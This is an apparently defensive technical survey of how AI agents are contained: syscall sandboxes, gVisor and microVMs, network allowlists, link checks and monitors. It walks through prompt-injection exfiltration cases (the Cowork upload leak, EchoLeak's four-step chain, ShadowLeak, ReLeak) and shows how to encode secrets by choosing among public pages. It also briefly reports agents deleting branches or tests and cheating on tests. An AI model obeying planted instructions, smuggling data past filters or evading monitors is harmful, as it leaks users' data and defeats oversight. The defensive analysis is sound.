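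The kernel enforces this separation, so it does not depend on the model recognising the planted instruction. However, Sandlock controls what each stage can reach, not what it writes in its output. The page could still make the comparison wrong. If the developer added a third stage that emailed the comparison, a hijacked second stage could include the confidential prices in the text. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that the developer has to choose a safe division of the task, and recommend combining pipelines with defences that track where data came from.

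### One command from the agent to the kernel

The earlier example of an agent that needs a date-handling library to fix a failing test shows how the parts work together. Suppose the library is malicious, and the developer's policy lets commands read system libraries, read and write project files, and connect only to the package index.

1. The agent makes a tool call to install the library. The harness passes the command to Sandlock, which creates a restricted process and attaches the supervisor.
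2. The process asks to launch the installer (`execve`). The supervisor freezes anything that could change the arguments, and the developer's function approves the launch.
3. The installer opens the project's settings file (`openat`). The file is inside the project, so Landlock allows this.
4. The installer asks to contact the package index (`connect`). The supervisor finds the address on the allowlist and makes the connection.
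5. The library's install script starts a command shell (`clone` and `execve`). The shell inherits all the restrictions. If the developer's function does not expect a shell at this point, it can refuse the launch.
6. The script tries to read the developer's private login key. No rule grants access to that folder, so Landlock refuses.
7. The script tries to connect to an unknown server. The address is not on the allowlist, so the supervisor refuses.
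8. The installer exits, and Sandlock merges or discards the files it wrote.

Sandlock blocks the theft whatever the agent's chain of thought contains. It would also block a direct request from the agent to open the key.

The unexpected shell is a harder case than the key or the unknown server because many legitimate packages start other programs, such as compilers, when they are installed. Sandlock has no built-in way to tell which programs are normal, so somebody has to write that into the function. If the script ignores the refusals and exits without an error, Sandlock also merges the files by default, leaving the malicious library in the project. The same restrictions apply if the agent later runs the tests in Sandlock, but not if the developer runs them in an ordinary terminal.

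### Measurements

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on an ordinary workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. They first ran ten checks to see whether it enforced its policies, including reads and writes outside the permitted folders, a connection to an unlisted server and a pipeline stage without access to private data. Sandlock passed all ten. These checks show that the rules work in simple cases, but they did not test whether skilled attackers could break out.

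Starting a trivial command in Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds, of which the sandbox added 5. The same command took about 44 times as long in Docker, which runs programs in containers (packaged environments that share the host's kernel). In a test with the database Redis, it handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76 percent of the unsandboxed speed. The Sandlock project's README gives a slightly lower figure for Sandlock, 97.1 percent of the unsandboxed speed.

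The Redis test used only Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it mostly measured the faster part of the design. Wang and Zheng timed the supervisor separately by sending short messages back and forth between two sandboxed programs. The median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible next to a language model call of at least a tenth of a second. They did not report how much capturing file changes slows a large software build, where the supervisor may have to handle thousands of file operations. Common tools such as Python, Node and make ran normally once they had access to their temporary folders, but no one has tested compatibility systematically.

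### Three places to put the boundary

Programs running under Sandlock still use the host's kernel, so a hostile program may be able to exploit a serious kernel flaw through a system call that Sandlock allows. Containers have the same weakness. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Two other designs separate the program further from the host.

gVisor, developed by Google, gives the program a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary process. This substitute, called the Sentry, intercepts all the program's system calls, and an attacker has to get past it before attacking the host's kernel directly. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40 percent slower. This hardly affected the agents'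 response times, since each call to the model took between half a second and three seconds. Software with unusual demands may also run into system calls that the substitute kernel handles differently.

A micro virtual machine, or microVM, goes further and gives the program its own small kernel on simulated hardware. To reach the host, an attacker would have to break out through the software that runs the virtual machine. Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that Amazon and several companies that host agents use Firecracker microVMs to run customers' code. The built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build use lighter forms of isolation.

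| | Filters on a shared kernel | User-space kernel | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sandlock | gVisor | Firecracker |
| Handles the program's system calls | Host's kernel | Substitute kernel | Separate guest kernel |
| Must be free of exploitable flaws | Host's kernel and Sandlock's supervisor | Substitute kernel and the parts of the host's kernel it uses | Virtual machine software and hardware isolation |
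| Approximate start-up time | 6 ms | 200 ms | 100 ms |
| Other costs | Small delay on supervised calls | Slower file access, some incompatibility | More work to share files, network ports and settings |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who themselves benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

The effect of these delays depends on how often the sandbox starts. If an agent runs 40 commands and each one waits 300 milliseconds for a new container, the task takes 12 seconds longer. A microVM that starts once for the whole job adds only a fraction of a second. The delays also matter less when the model is slow. *Airlock* (2026), which tested another agent sandbox, found that calls to the model took more than 70 percent of the total time, so a 23 percent increase in the average time of a local tool call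 had a much smaller effect on the user. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for sharing the kernel than Wang and Zheng's comparison suggests.

Convenience may be a better argument, since many developers use no sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, most of them engineers, and found that only 26 used one. Of the rest, 60 percent had never considered it. The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis's own contacts, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a sandbox that needs no administrator rights or special images has an obvious advantage for such developers.

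A microVM's stronger boundary is worth the extra effort against a determined attacker, and Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs for machines that run hostile code from several customers. But a microVM protects the host, not whatever the user puts inside it. Prasakis's microVM sandbox gives the agent the current project folder, and Prasakis lists as an accepted risk that the agent may read, change or destroy anything there. A microVM also doesn't restrict the program's calls to its own guest kernel, so it needs additional controls to distinguish between individual files or commands. Sakkinen recommends running a fine-grained sandbox, which protects personal files, inside a gVisor container, which protects the rest of the system.

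### What a system call does not reveal

All three designs have to judge an action from very little information. Suppose the user asks the agent to repair a failing test, and the agent deletes the test file. The kernel receives a request to delete a file from a folder where the agent is allowed to delete files. It would receive the same request if the agent were cleaning up its own temporary file. Stronger isolation would not prevent the deletion, because the agent has stayed within its permissions.

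A developer could prevent this deletion by making the test folder read-only, but then the agent could not add new tests when the user asked for them. The right rule therefore depends on the task. Sandlock's programmable function helps somewhat, because the harness may have a record of which tool the agent has called and of the agent's earlier actions. But the function can only use the information the harness passes to it.

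A dry run leaves the decision to a person, who can see the test file in the list of deletions and object. This works well for a handful of changes but less well for hundreds, since the list gives only each file's name and whether the agent added, modified or deleted it. A reasoning monitor could be more useful here, since agents that cheat on tests have often written so in their reasoning.

Permitted programs create the same difficulty on the network. A developer may let an agent use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, to download updates from a hosting service. Git can also upload the company's private code to a stranger's account on that service. The program and the destination are the same in both cases, and encryption hides the rest of the request from the kernel. Sandlock can distinguish some of these requests by sending them through a local proxy that checks the web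 address and request type, but the proxy can read encrypted traffic only if the program accepts the proxy's certificate. Without these checks, the allowlist can only approve or refuse the hosting service as a whole.

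## Claude's network allowlist and leaks through permitted addresses

Anthropic has run into this limit of allowlists with its own agents. Claude Code, which writes software, and Claude Cowork, which does general office work on a user's computer, both use a filter that checks the destination of network traffic from the commands they run. In what Anthropic calls its most consequential incident, files left through an address that the filter had correctly allowed.

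### A proxy outside the sandbox

A command in Claude Code's sandbox has no direct route to the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, on Linux the command runs in a separate network environment with no connection to the real one, while on a Mac the operating system blocks its outside connections. The command must instead go through a proxy, a program that runs on the same machine outside the sandbox and makes connections on the command's behalf. The proxy checks the name of the requested host, such as pypi.org for Python packages, against an allowlist.

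The allowlist starts empty. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally asks the developer, who can allow the host for that session or permanently. An organisation can set Claude Code to refuse new hosts automatically instead of asking. The restrictions also apply to every program the command starts.

Most download tools can use a proxy, but many database clients try to connect directly, which fails even when the host is on the allowlist. This is inconvenient, but it follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, since a program that doesn't use the proxy gets no network access.

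The sandbox meets Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked only if someone configures the sandbox to do so. It is off by default and covers only shell commands, so Claude's web-fetching tool and the local servers that connect Claude to other software run outside it. Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing, and Claude may ask to retry a failed command outside it. Administrators can disable both of these behaviors in settings.

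### Why network limits need file limits

Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025. *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file limits and network limits are each ineffective without the other. A hijacked agent with free network access could read the developer's login keys and send them to an attacker. If it instead had free access to files, it could gain network access by altering a program or settings file that is later used outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore protects its own settings and the shell's startup files, even inside folders where commands are allowed to write.

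The limits on reading are looser. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the developer lists them as off limits. For files the developer hasn't listed, the network filter is the main obstacle to theft.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a controlled exercise from that February in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so they don't show how often such tricks work in general. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier comparing the agent's action with the user's request would have found that they matched. A monitor reading the agent's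 reasoning might well have seen only an agent doing what its user asked. Blocking either access to the credentials file or the connection to the outside address would have prevented the theft.

### Fewer permission prompts

Before the sandbox existed, Claude Code asked users to approve most commands that could change anything. Users approved about 93 percent of these prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Most commands inside the sandbox can run without a prompt because the operating system limits the damage they can do. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission prompts by 84 percent.

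The figure measures interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether developers examined the remaining prompts more carefully. It suggests that most of the commands Anthropic's staff used to approve by hand could run within fixed limits.

### What a filter can read

A filter can control more when it can read more of the traffic. Suppose a program uploads a confidential price list to a file-storage service that the developer has allowed.

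| Level of inspection | What the filter can read | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The server's numerical address and port | Which of the services at that address the program is using |
| Domain name | The name of the storage service | Whose account receives the file |
| Encrypted connection | The time, duration and amount of data | What the data is |
| Full request | The account's credential, the type of request, the path and the file itself | Whether the user would approve, and anything hidden in ordinary-looking content |

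Filtering by address is simple and works with any program. But services change their addresses, and several services may share one address, so the list needs constant maintenance. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for Codex, warns that users of its sample firewall should refresh the addresses behind permitted names.

Domain names are easier to maintain, but Claude Code's proxy relies on the program to supply the name. Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list.

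Measuring how much data is sent over an encrypted connection also takes little compute, and might reveal that someone is copying an entire codebase. But it will miss a stolen password, which is only a few bytes long, and large uploads can be legitimate.

To read the full request, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. Some programs reject the proxy's certificate and so cannot connect. Requests to Amazon's cloud services carry a signature calculated from their contents, so the proxy must re-sign any request it changes. Claude Code's proxy cannot do this for some kinds of upload. The proxy also handles passwords and private files in readable form, so a bug in it can do more damage.

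Anthropic's earlier documentation, *Sandboxing*, told developers who needed this level of inspection to supply their own proxy. Claude Code has since added an experimental option to decrypt traffic itself, but only so the proxy can insert credentials, not filter content.

### The leak through Anthropic's own service

Cowork has a stronger sandbox than Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has shared. In the first version the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out for this reason but left code execution inside.

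Cowork's allowlist had to include `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork cannot work without Anthropic's service. That service also lets any customer upload files to an account. Outside researchers showed that instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the folder's other files to the attacker's account. Anthropic said the sandbox had worked perfectly even though the data was exfiltrated, since the proxy checked the upload's destination and found it on the list.

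In Lampson's terms, the upload service was a storage channel, and everyone involved knew it existed. The mistake was to assume that permission to contact Anthropic meant permission to contact only the user's own account there.

TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes an earlier report of the same kind of leak. Anthropic first classified it as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, but later accepted that such reports were in scope. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the flaw's discovery to October 2025. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor found the flaw again in Cowork and complained that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

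Anthropic concludes that defences in the model could not have helped in either the phishing test or the Cowork leak, because there was nothing anomalous for them to catch. This is convincing for the phishing test but less so for the Cowork leak, where the agent took its instructions from a file and used a credential its user had not supplied. A monitor reading the agent's chain of thought might have detected this, but it would have had to do so before the upload finished. Afterwards, as Anthropic says of such leaks in general, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

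The virtual machine also made outside monitoring harder. Companies often install software that checks employees' computers for signs of intrusion, but this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but acknowledges that these are no substitute for live monitoring.

Anthropic's account recommends treating each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits everything a program can do there. By this standard, many ordinary lists permit a great deal. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the cloud version of Claude Code permits well over a hundred domains by default, including code-hosting sites and large cloud platforms where strangers can also have accounts. Even a service that only supplies software can be risky, as OpenAI found when a package mirror gave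 its agents a way out.

### Checking the account and the action

To fix the leak in Cowork, Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts requests to Anthropic's service. It accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that machine for that session, so an upload to someone else's account fails. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

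The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine so that it can tell which requests come from Cowork. To Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program. This placement meets Anderson's standard of tamper-proofing less well, because hostile code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

A rule can also limit what an agent does with the right account. The cloud version of Claude Code sends its GitHub operations through a separate proxy. An agent can upload changes only to the branch it is working on, and its requests to GitHub's programming interface reach only repositories that the user has attached to the session. These limits would stop the upload to a stranger's repository that an ordinary allowlist lets through. Docker's sandboxes have more general rules for web traffic, which can specify the request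 type, path and query. A developer could let an agent read bug reports from a service without letting it post anything.

Rules like these take more work to write, and they have to change when the service does. Restricting the type of request also gives less protection than it appears to. A request that only fetches a page still sends an address to the server, and the address of a link or image can contain data.

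Custom filters can also have bugs. SecurityWeek reports two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox, both since fixed. One caused a setting meant to block all outside traffic to allow all of it. Anthropic found that the standard components in its products, such as the virtual machine software and gVisor, held up well, while the parts it had built itself failed. But a filter that tells customers' accounts apart usually has to be built for each service.

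### Keeping credentials out of reach

Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine, so code running inside the virtual machine cannot steal them. It gives the virtual machine a token with fewer powers, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login.

Claude Code can do something similar for commands that need to log in to other services. The developer marks a credential as masked, and the command receives a placeholder instead. When the command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential. If malicious code copies the placeholder and sends it elsewhere, the recipient gets nothing useful. The developer should name the hosts for each credential, because otherwise the proxy will insert it in requests to every host on the allowlist.

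Masking stops a hijacked agent from stealing a credential but not from misusing it. The agent could still ask the proxy to delete a repository if the credential allowed that, so the credential needs narrow permissions. Masking the user's credentials also would not have prevented the Cowork leak, because the attacker supplied a credential and wanted the user's files. A filter therefore has to reject unfamiliar credentials as well as protect the user's.

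### Treating name lookups as traffic

Connecting to a host by name requires looking up its numerical address. The lookup may reach a server controlled by the domain's owner, so the hostname can carry a small amount of text out of the sandbox even if the filter then refuses the connection. A careful design checks the name before looking it up.

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox cannot send ordinary DNS lookups themselves, and the proxy looks up a name only after finding it on the allowlist. The cloud version also logs the names that programs request, which gives investigators some evidence if a leak occurs.

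A proxy also needs to check the address that a permitted domain name resolves to, because the domain's owner can point it at a private machine inside the developer's network or at the developer's own computer. Until a recent update, Claude Code's proxy connected to any address the lookup returned. It now refuses names that resolve only to the local machine or to certain special addresses, but it still allows connections to private company networks.

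Codex also blocks private addresses, but OpenAI describes its check as "best-effort" because the address a hostname resolves to can change between the check and the connection. Watson found the same gap between check and use in system-call filters. OpenAI notes that closing the gap would require connecting to the exact address the filter checked, as Sandlock does.

### Codex starts without internet access

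By default, OpenAI's Codex gives the agent's commands no network access, which avoids many of these problems. On a developer's own computer, Codex asks for approval before running a command that needs the network.

In the cloud, Codex works in two phases. First, a setup script with full internet access installs the software the project needs. Codex then removes any stored secrets, and the agent starts work offline. In the earlier example, a date-handling library listed in the setup script would already be installed. If the agent later needed a different library, it could not download it.

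The setup phase still runs third-party install scripts while the secrets are present, so a malicious package could steal them before the agent starts. Separating setup from the agent's work mainly protects against an agent that later reads a hostile instruction.

Codex can search the web even when its commands have no network access. By default, the search tool returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

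On a developer's own computer, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access unless the developer also enables a separate proxy to apply an allowlist. For cloud tasks, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a choice between an empty allowlist, a preset list of about 70 domains for common software dependencies, and the whole internet. Users can also limit requests to types meant for reading.

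The preset list has the same weakness as Anthropic's. PromptArmor says in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that several of the permitted domains can be used to take data out and that researchers have demonstrated leaks through them. The firm sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the list does include GitHub and other services where people can upload files.

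### Can an agent work with a tight allowlist?

Confining an agent this tightly could make it useless, because software development constantly requires new packages, documentation and services. The developers' own accounts partly support this objection. In March 2026 Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring. OpenAI says that choosing the right domains may take "some trial and error". Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Bun, a popular tool for installing JavaScript packages, has known problems with the cloud version's proxy.

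Developers can get around such problems by running some commands outside the sandbox, but those commands then have the developer's full access. If the agent can edit a script that the developer has exempted, it can run any code with that access. An allowlist that is too tight may therefore be less safe than a slightly broader one that doesn't need exemptions.

Both companies nevertheless use restricted agents for real work. The 84 percent fall in prompts was among Anthropic's staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company gives Codex no open-ended internet access. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also lets a few routine commands, such as viewing proposed code changes on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. Its published example permits all of OpenAI's domains, much as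 Cowork permitted Anthropic's. OpenAI requires staff to log in to Codex through its company workspace. This controls which account Codex uses, but would not by itself stop another program from contacting OpenAI under a different account.

Neither company's figures measure how many more tasks an agent could finish with unrestricted access, so the amount of work lost to the restrictions is unknown. It probably varies a lot by task. Repairing a program whose dependencies are already installed may need no network access, while researching a new supplier could involve dozens of unfamiliar sites.

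A newer feature of Claude Code reduces the need to predict every destination. When a developer uses the sandbox with auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, Claude lists the extra hosts each command needs. The reviewer considers the command and the hosts together, and if it approves, those hosts open only until the command finishes. This keeps the permanent list short. The proxy still enforces the reviewer's decisions, but those decisions depend on a model's judgement, which can be wrong.

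## EchoLeak and links that carry data out

The filters in Claude Code and Codex check connections made by the agent's commands. But an agent can also send data out by answering a question, because the software that displays the answer may make a connection of its own. In 2025 researchers showed that an outsider could use this to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email, documents and chats.

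### How an answer becomes a request

A web address identifies the page a server should send, but it can also contain other information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives a harmless example. A user who lives in London asks where to buy a car, and ChatGPT replies with a link to `example.com/car_search/London`. Opening the link sends the user's city to the car site. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so the site's owner can read it later.

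A link normally sends nothing until somebody clicks it, but a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the agent's answer. PromptArmor warns that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram also request linked pages automatically to show previews. If an attacker can get an agent to put private data in the address of an image or previewed link, the data leaves without a click. The agent doesn't need a tool for sending messages, and the user may notice nothing more than a broken image.

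Researchers knew about this problem before 2025. The security blog Embrace The Red reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to its post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. That May, Microsoft stopped its Bing chatbot from loading most images. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a later leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a malicious email made the assistant hide the user's inbox data in a link. The user had to click the link for the data to leak, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

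### The EchoLeak chain

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Copilot that attackers could exploit without the user clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at the security firm Aim Security found it. To answer a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and puts whatever seems relevant into the model's prompt. Anyone can email an employee, so an outsider's text can end up in the same prompt as confidential documents. EchoLeak put everything in that prompt at risk, including the earlier conversation.

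The attack had four steps, and Microsoft had a defence at three of them:

1. The attacker sent the employee an email containing instructions. Microsoft's classifier, a model trained to detect prompt injection, let it through because the instructions seemed to be meant for the human recipient.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about something else. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The employee did not have to open the email.
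3. The model followed the instructions and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. Copilot had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but the filter did not recognise every way of writing one.
4. The browser displayed the answer and requested the image. Microsoft's content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load images from, would have blocked the attacker's own domain. But the policy allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, and this service passed the data on to the attacker.

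The browser applied the policy correctly in the last step. As in the Cowork leak, the list allowed a domain without limiting what someone could do there. Here the permitted service forwarded the data to a server that the list would have blocked.

Copilot normally cites the sources of its answers, but instructions in the email also made Copilot omit it from the citations, so an employee who saw a strange answer would have had little to investigate. According to Ravia, a company's administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

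### How Microsoft fixed it

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw was publicly disclosed on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

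*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes some of the changes to Copilot, based on public reports. Copilot began to strip more kinds of links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside emails out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. The second change addresses the cause more directly. If Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, the planted instructions would not reach the model. But this also makes Copilot less useful, since an employee comparing a new supplier's emailed offer with the company's budget needs Copilot to use both.

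Reddy and Gujral also list defences they expect would stop the final request, including an allowlist of addresses, a strict content security policy, a relay that loads only images the company has signed, and human approval, but they did not test any of them. Since EchoLeak went through an approved domain, an allowlist or content security policy would have helped only if it also excluded services that fetch pages for other people.

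### OpenAI's check of the exact address

ChatGPT had similar leaks. OpenAI first added a check on links in December 2023, but Embrace The Red found ways around it, and the Mac and iPhone apps lacked it. Researchers later demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can search a user's email and the web to write a report. A malicious email made the agent send data from the inbox to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have had no record of it.

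OpenAI restricted the agent's use of links, but *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that researchers could still extract data a little at a time. OpenAI then barred ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they appeared in a public index or the user had supplied them.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough because many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and that a strict list would also produce too many warnings. OpenAI therefore checks whether the whole address was already public, independently of the user's conversation. If it was, it is unlikely to contain that user's secrets.

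The decision works as follows:

1. A crawler, which is a program that explores the public web, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it.
4. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

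Suppose the London car buyer has also told ChatGPT about a budget of £18,450. The crawler has already found `example.com/car_search/London`, so the agent can load that page. It has never found `example.com/car_search/London?budget=18450`, so the agent needs the user's approval to load that address. A domain allowlist would either allow both addresses or block both, because they share a domain.

This rule would probably have stopped EchoLeak if Microsoft had applied it to images in Copilot's answers. The image address contained data from a private conversation, so a crawler would not have seen it before, even though the address belonged to a Microsoft service.

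The check can also block harmless addresses. A crawler may not have found a page published this morning, and it cannot reach pages that require a login. If a site asks OpenAI not to catalogue it, ChatGPT requests confirmation for every link to that site. Users then have to judge the address themselves, which is easy when it contains a readable budget but much harder when the data is encoded. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT apparently also accepts any address the user has typed into the conversation, which avoids some unnecessary warnings.

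### Information in the choice of page

Even if every address is public, the agent's choice among them can reveal something about the user. The London page passes the check, but loading it still shows the car site that the user is interested in London.

Suppose the site has 1,024 such pages, all in the crawler's records, and a planted instruction makes the choice of page depend on a secret. If every page is equally likely, one fetch can signal log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. An observer who began with about a million equally likely possibilities for the secret would be left with about a thousand. More generally, a sequence of *k* fetches, each from *N* equally likely pages, can carry

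*k* × log₂(*N*) bits.

A six-digit code has a million possible values, or slightly less than 20 bits, so two fetches could reveal it. A document of 10,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, would take 8,000 fetches, though compression could reduce this considerably. The check therefore makes it much harder to steal a long document but does little to protect a short password or a yes-or-no answer. This resembles Lampson's proposal to limit the capacity of a channel that is impractical to close.

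The attacker still has to see which pages the agent requested, and in what order. Embrace The Red suggests saving a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. In the example, a ban on repeat visits would prevent the 8,000 fetches, since the agent would run out of pages after 1,024. But fetching two different pages could still carry almost 20 bits, enough for the six-digit code.

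Claude's web-fetching tool had a related weakness. Willison (2026) describes how researchers used links in pages that the tool had fetched to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by preventing the tool from following such links. This closes the channel more firmly than a limit on repeat visits, but it also stops the tool from following references from one page to the next, which is a normal part of research.

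OpenAI's check also works only where developers use it. Embrace The Red considers it a significant improvement but worries that OpenAI teams may build new features without it, as happened with the phone and Mac apps. Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked applies here to every part of a product that can load an address.

### What the agent's reasoning would have revealed

In these cases the agent was misled, so it had no motive to hide what it was doing. That should make its reasoning easier to monitor, provided it writes that reasoning out. According to Ravia, Copilot used GPT-4, which does not normally write out its reasoning before answering. A monitor might therefore have had only the prompt and the answer to check during the EchoLeak attack.

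A newer model might have reasoned that a company guide required it to include an image with certain details in its web address. That plan doesn't sound hostile, so to recognise the attack, the monitor would have to know that the "guide" came from an outsider and that the employee had asked for something else. The monitor would still be in a better position than Microsoft's classifier, which had to judge the email before anyone knew which private data Copilot would combine with it.

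OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting them is like detecting a lie without the necessary context. Its example is an email that asked an assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system and claimed the assistant had full authorisation. The attack worked half the time in testing. An agent that accepted the claim would probably mention the authorisation in its reasoning, and a monitor could accept it too.

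OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker whose employer limits the size of refunds because customers will sometimes deceive the worker. The link check similarly limits what a deceived agent can send. OpenAI says that in most cases it knows of, the model's training makes it refuse requests to send data out, and the check is meant for the rest.

A reasoning monitor could be more useful when an agent leaks data by choosing among public pages. Each address looks ordinary, so the link check would not flag it. The agent would have to work out which page corresponds to which piece of information, and if it wrote this down, the scheme would be obvious to a reader. But a capable model might do such a simple lookup without writing it out.

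The monitor also has to act before the answer appears, because a browser requests any image in it almost immediately. To stop EchoLeak, Microsoft would have had to hold each answer until the monitor had finished checking it.

### Later changes to Copilot and ChatGPT

Copilot has continued to leak data through web addresses. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a chain of flaws in Copilot's enterprise search that could expose emails, meeting details and login codes after a user clicked one link. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it, according to The Next Web. Willison reports another case, in which Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent, could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Images in those messages could carry data to an attacker when the user viewed them.

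On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more attacks that need no click. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as successors to EchoLeak, and each also starts with an email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The image request went through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), so a Microsoft service once again carried the data to the attacker. The sandbox's documented block on outgoing traffic failed, so the code could reach the outside world.

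Microsoft fixed the flaws behind the three attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no affected customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The attacks' repeated use of Microsoft's own services supports that view. A check on exact addresses might have caught the image request, but stopping code that opens its own connection requires a working egress filter.

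By March 2026, OpenAI had extended its link check, now called Safe Url, to searches and page visits in Deep Research and to page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser. In February, it also announced Lockdown Mode, a stricter option for people at higher risk of attack. As Willison noted, OpenAI began offering the mode to personal accounts in June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages. OpenAI says this keeps live browsing requests from leaving its network, so an outside site cannot learn anything from which page the agent opens. The user loses access to current information and some features. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that a saved page or uploaded file may still contain a prompt injection, which could make the answer wrong even if no data leaves.

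## Claude Code's auto mode, a gate that does not read reasoning

Checks on addresses and links can keep data from leaving, but an agent can do serious damage without sending anything out. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. In another, it tried to change the structure of a live database. Claude was trying to help both times. Preventing the damage would have required checking whether the user had authorised the action.

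In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews tool calls before they run. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), presented it as a safer alternative to a setting that turns off all permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, and users approved 97 percent of the prompts they received. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most subscription plans.

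### Which actions skip the classifier

Many tool calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read, such as text search. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier reviews almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

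Developers can also write rules that approve particular commands in advance. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules still apply, although Anthropic warns that they can approve a command with a destructive option the developer did not foresee. A stricter setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier.

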